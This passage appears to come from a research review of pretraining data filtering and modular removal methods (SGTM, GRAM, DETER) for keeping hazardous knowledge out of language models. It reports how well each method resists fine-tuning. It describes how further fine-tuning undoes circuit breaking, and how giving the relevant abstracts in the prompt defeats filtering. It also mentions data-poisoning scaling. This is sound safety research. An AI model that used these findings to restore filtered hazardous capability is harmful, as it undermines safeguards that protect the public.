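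| Hazardous subjects | About chance when the model had to score each answer separately; a smaller drop on multiple-choice questions | From 33.7% to 30.8% correct, where chance is 25% |
| Other subjects | No observed loss | No significant loss at the chosen threshold |
| After further training on the subject | Still resistant after 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens | Not tested |
| With the information in the prompt | The model can use it | Not tested |

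Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction in accuracy above chance, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. The effect is modest, and the model knew little about the subject to begin with, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter would work on a more capable model.

Their comparison of classifiers may be more useful to other developers. On artificial test documents, the best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what to flag. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples did almost as well and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus. Yet a model trained on data filtered by both in sequence did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A good test score for a classifier is therefore weak evidence that it will filter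 well.

O'Brien and colleagues provide much stronger evidence of durability. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred updates of further training. One of the most robust, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not change what the filtered models knew about the hazardous subjects. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 updates is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone who can do a hundred can probably do more. Good training texts may be harder to obtain than compute. The WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble.

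Filtering gave no protection when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking did prevent correct answers in this test, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood further training followed by questions that included the abstract. A user who can find the right paper could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

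Companies publish little about their filters. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the training data of its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies avoid revealing such details because of competition and concerns about copyright.

### The effect of missed text

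In the research on incomplete forget sets, a few missed examples could be enough to restore a pattern, and filters have the same weakness. Rathi and Radford tested this by randomly reversing some of their classifier's decisions. The classifier already disagreed with about 11% of the reference labels, and reversing one decision in ten would raise this to about 19%. The first added errors did the most harm, and later ones made less difference because the filter was already much weaker.

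Experiments showed that a developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. This approach takes more compute and somewhat reduces performance on those subjects. Filtering also has to start early, because leaving the corpus unfiltered for the first 40% of training made the filter about ten times less effective.

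Larger models could make missed text a bigger problem. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which the number of poisoned documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and corpora grew. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, a developer whose corpus becomes ten times larger has to cut the share of hazardous documents it misses to a tenth.

SGTM is designed to work with incomplete labels by confining the unwanted knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete.

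1. Before training, reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject.
2. When a text is labelled as unwanted, update only the reserved part.
3. When a text is confidently labelled as harmless, switch the reserved part off and update the rest.
4. When a text has no clear label, update everything. Missed documents end up in this group.
5. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The researchers call the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million *leakage*, and here it was about 0.007. With document filtering, leakage is 1 by definition,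 because the model learns from missed text in the normal way.

Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. This is probably because once the reserved part has specialised in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes that part too. The method made the model somewhat worse at English. Using it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia required the equivalent of 5% to 6% more compute. The models were tiny by current standards, and neither Spanish nor general biology is a hazardous subject.

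Roland and colleagues tested a related method, GRAM, on models with 800 million parameters. GRAM adds a separate module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. A company can leave a module out of the public version and switch it on for authorised users, so it doesn't have to train a separate model for each group. To measure how much knowledge remained without a module, they used a *compute ratio*, the fraction of its training after which an ordinary model predicts the removed subject as well as the model without that module does.

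With complete labels, document filtering and GRAM performed about equally well. When half the training data had no labels, the ratio was 0.85 for document filtering and 0.60 for GRAM. A ratio of 0.85 means the filtered model was as good on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training.

A ratio of 0.60 corresponds to a slowdown of about 1.7, far below Rathi and Radford's 7,000, but the two slowdowns were measured differently. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from their medical test texts, while Roland and colleagues averaged the loss over whole scientific papers, in which most words are ordinary. Roland and colleagues' sensitive subjects also made up only about 1% of the training data, so the ordinary model had not learned much about them either.

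### Training against the removed documents

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the text its filter removes to make the removed knowledge harder to restore, whereas filters normally discard that text. The filter removes the most medical documents in FineWeb-Edu, which account for 20% of the dataset's tokens. The model trains normally on the rest, but after every 50 updates it gets one gradient ascent update on the most medical quarter of the removed text. The normal updates that follow help preserve everything else the model has learned.

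They then fine-tuned each model on medical research articles until it predicted such articles as well as a model trained without any filter. The table shows how many tokens this took.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering followed by RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token removal | 160,000 | 230,000 |
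| DETER | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the larger model, DETER required about 20 times as much medical text as document filtering alone, with almost no increase in loss on general text. But it made the model worse at biology questions, and even two million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's training data.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried two versions of gradient ascent that targeted only the medical tokens in the removed documents. In their smallest models, undoing these took 2.43 and 2.94 times as much text as undoing document filtering, compared with 3.05 times for gradient ascent on whole documents. The more selective version did slightly less damage to biology relative to medicine, with a ratio of 1.04 compared with 1.11 for whole documents.

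Removing text therefore worked better by token, while training against it worked better by document. These results are compatible because filtering whole documents out of a mixed corpus also removes a lot of useful text, whereas DETER's extra updates use only the most medical documents, which contain little else worth protecting. Errors in the token labels may also have weakened the token-level versions. The researchers expect precision to matter more if larger training runs have to use documents that are less purely medical.

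Each classifier mistake has two effects in this method. When the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns from that document as usual, and the extra updates never use it. A harmless document with a very high score is lost as training data, and the model also trains against its content.

### Measured costs and what they leave open

All these results measure how much effort it took to restore particular knowledge to particular models using particular methods. Differential privacy comes with a proof that covers every possible attacker, but filters have been tested only against the attacks researchers have tried, and someone may find an easier one. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this about their own tests. The measured effort is therefore an upper limit on the least effort an attacker would need, whereas a guarantee would require a lower limit.

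The measured amount of training needed to restore filtered knowledge also depends heavily on what counts as recovery. Document filtering lasted for 100,000 tokens of further training in the larger model tested by Glarou and Jaggi, about 85 million in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, and at least 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi counted the knowledge as restored once the filtered model predicted research articles as accurately as an unfiltered model trained on web pages. Some of that quick improvement may have come from learning how research articles are written. *Deep Ignorance* instead tested models with factual questions, which is closer to what a developer wants to know.

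Accepting these drawbacks does not limit what a model can infer from text that the filter correctly kept. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text about medicine, but the goal is to find text that improves medical ability, some of which may never mention medicine. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available, but says researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

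*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained without any images that the filter had labelled unsafe still produced unsafe pictures, at a rate of 9.6% even with a text encoder designed for safety. Other filters classed only 1% of the training images as unsafe, and the paper concludes that missed images cannot explain the rest of the unsafe output. An image model can presumably combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture, much as a language model can combine scattered hints.

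Filtering would be particularly difficult for the six-step process because a classifier scores each document or token separately. If every step looks like ordinary chemistry, none of the papers gets a high score, although together they describe the whole process. Someone who knows the process would first have to choose a step to remove and label examples of it, and those labels would show which step matters.
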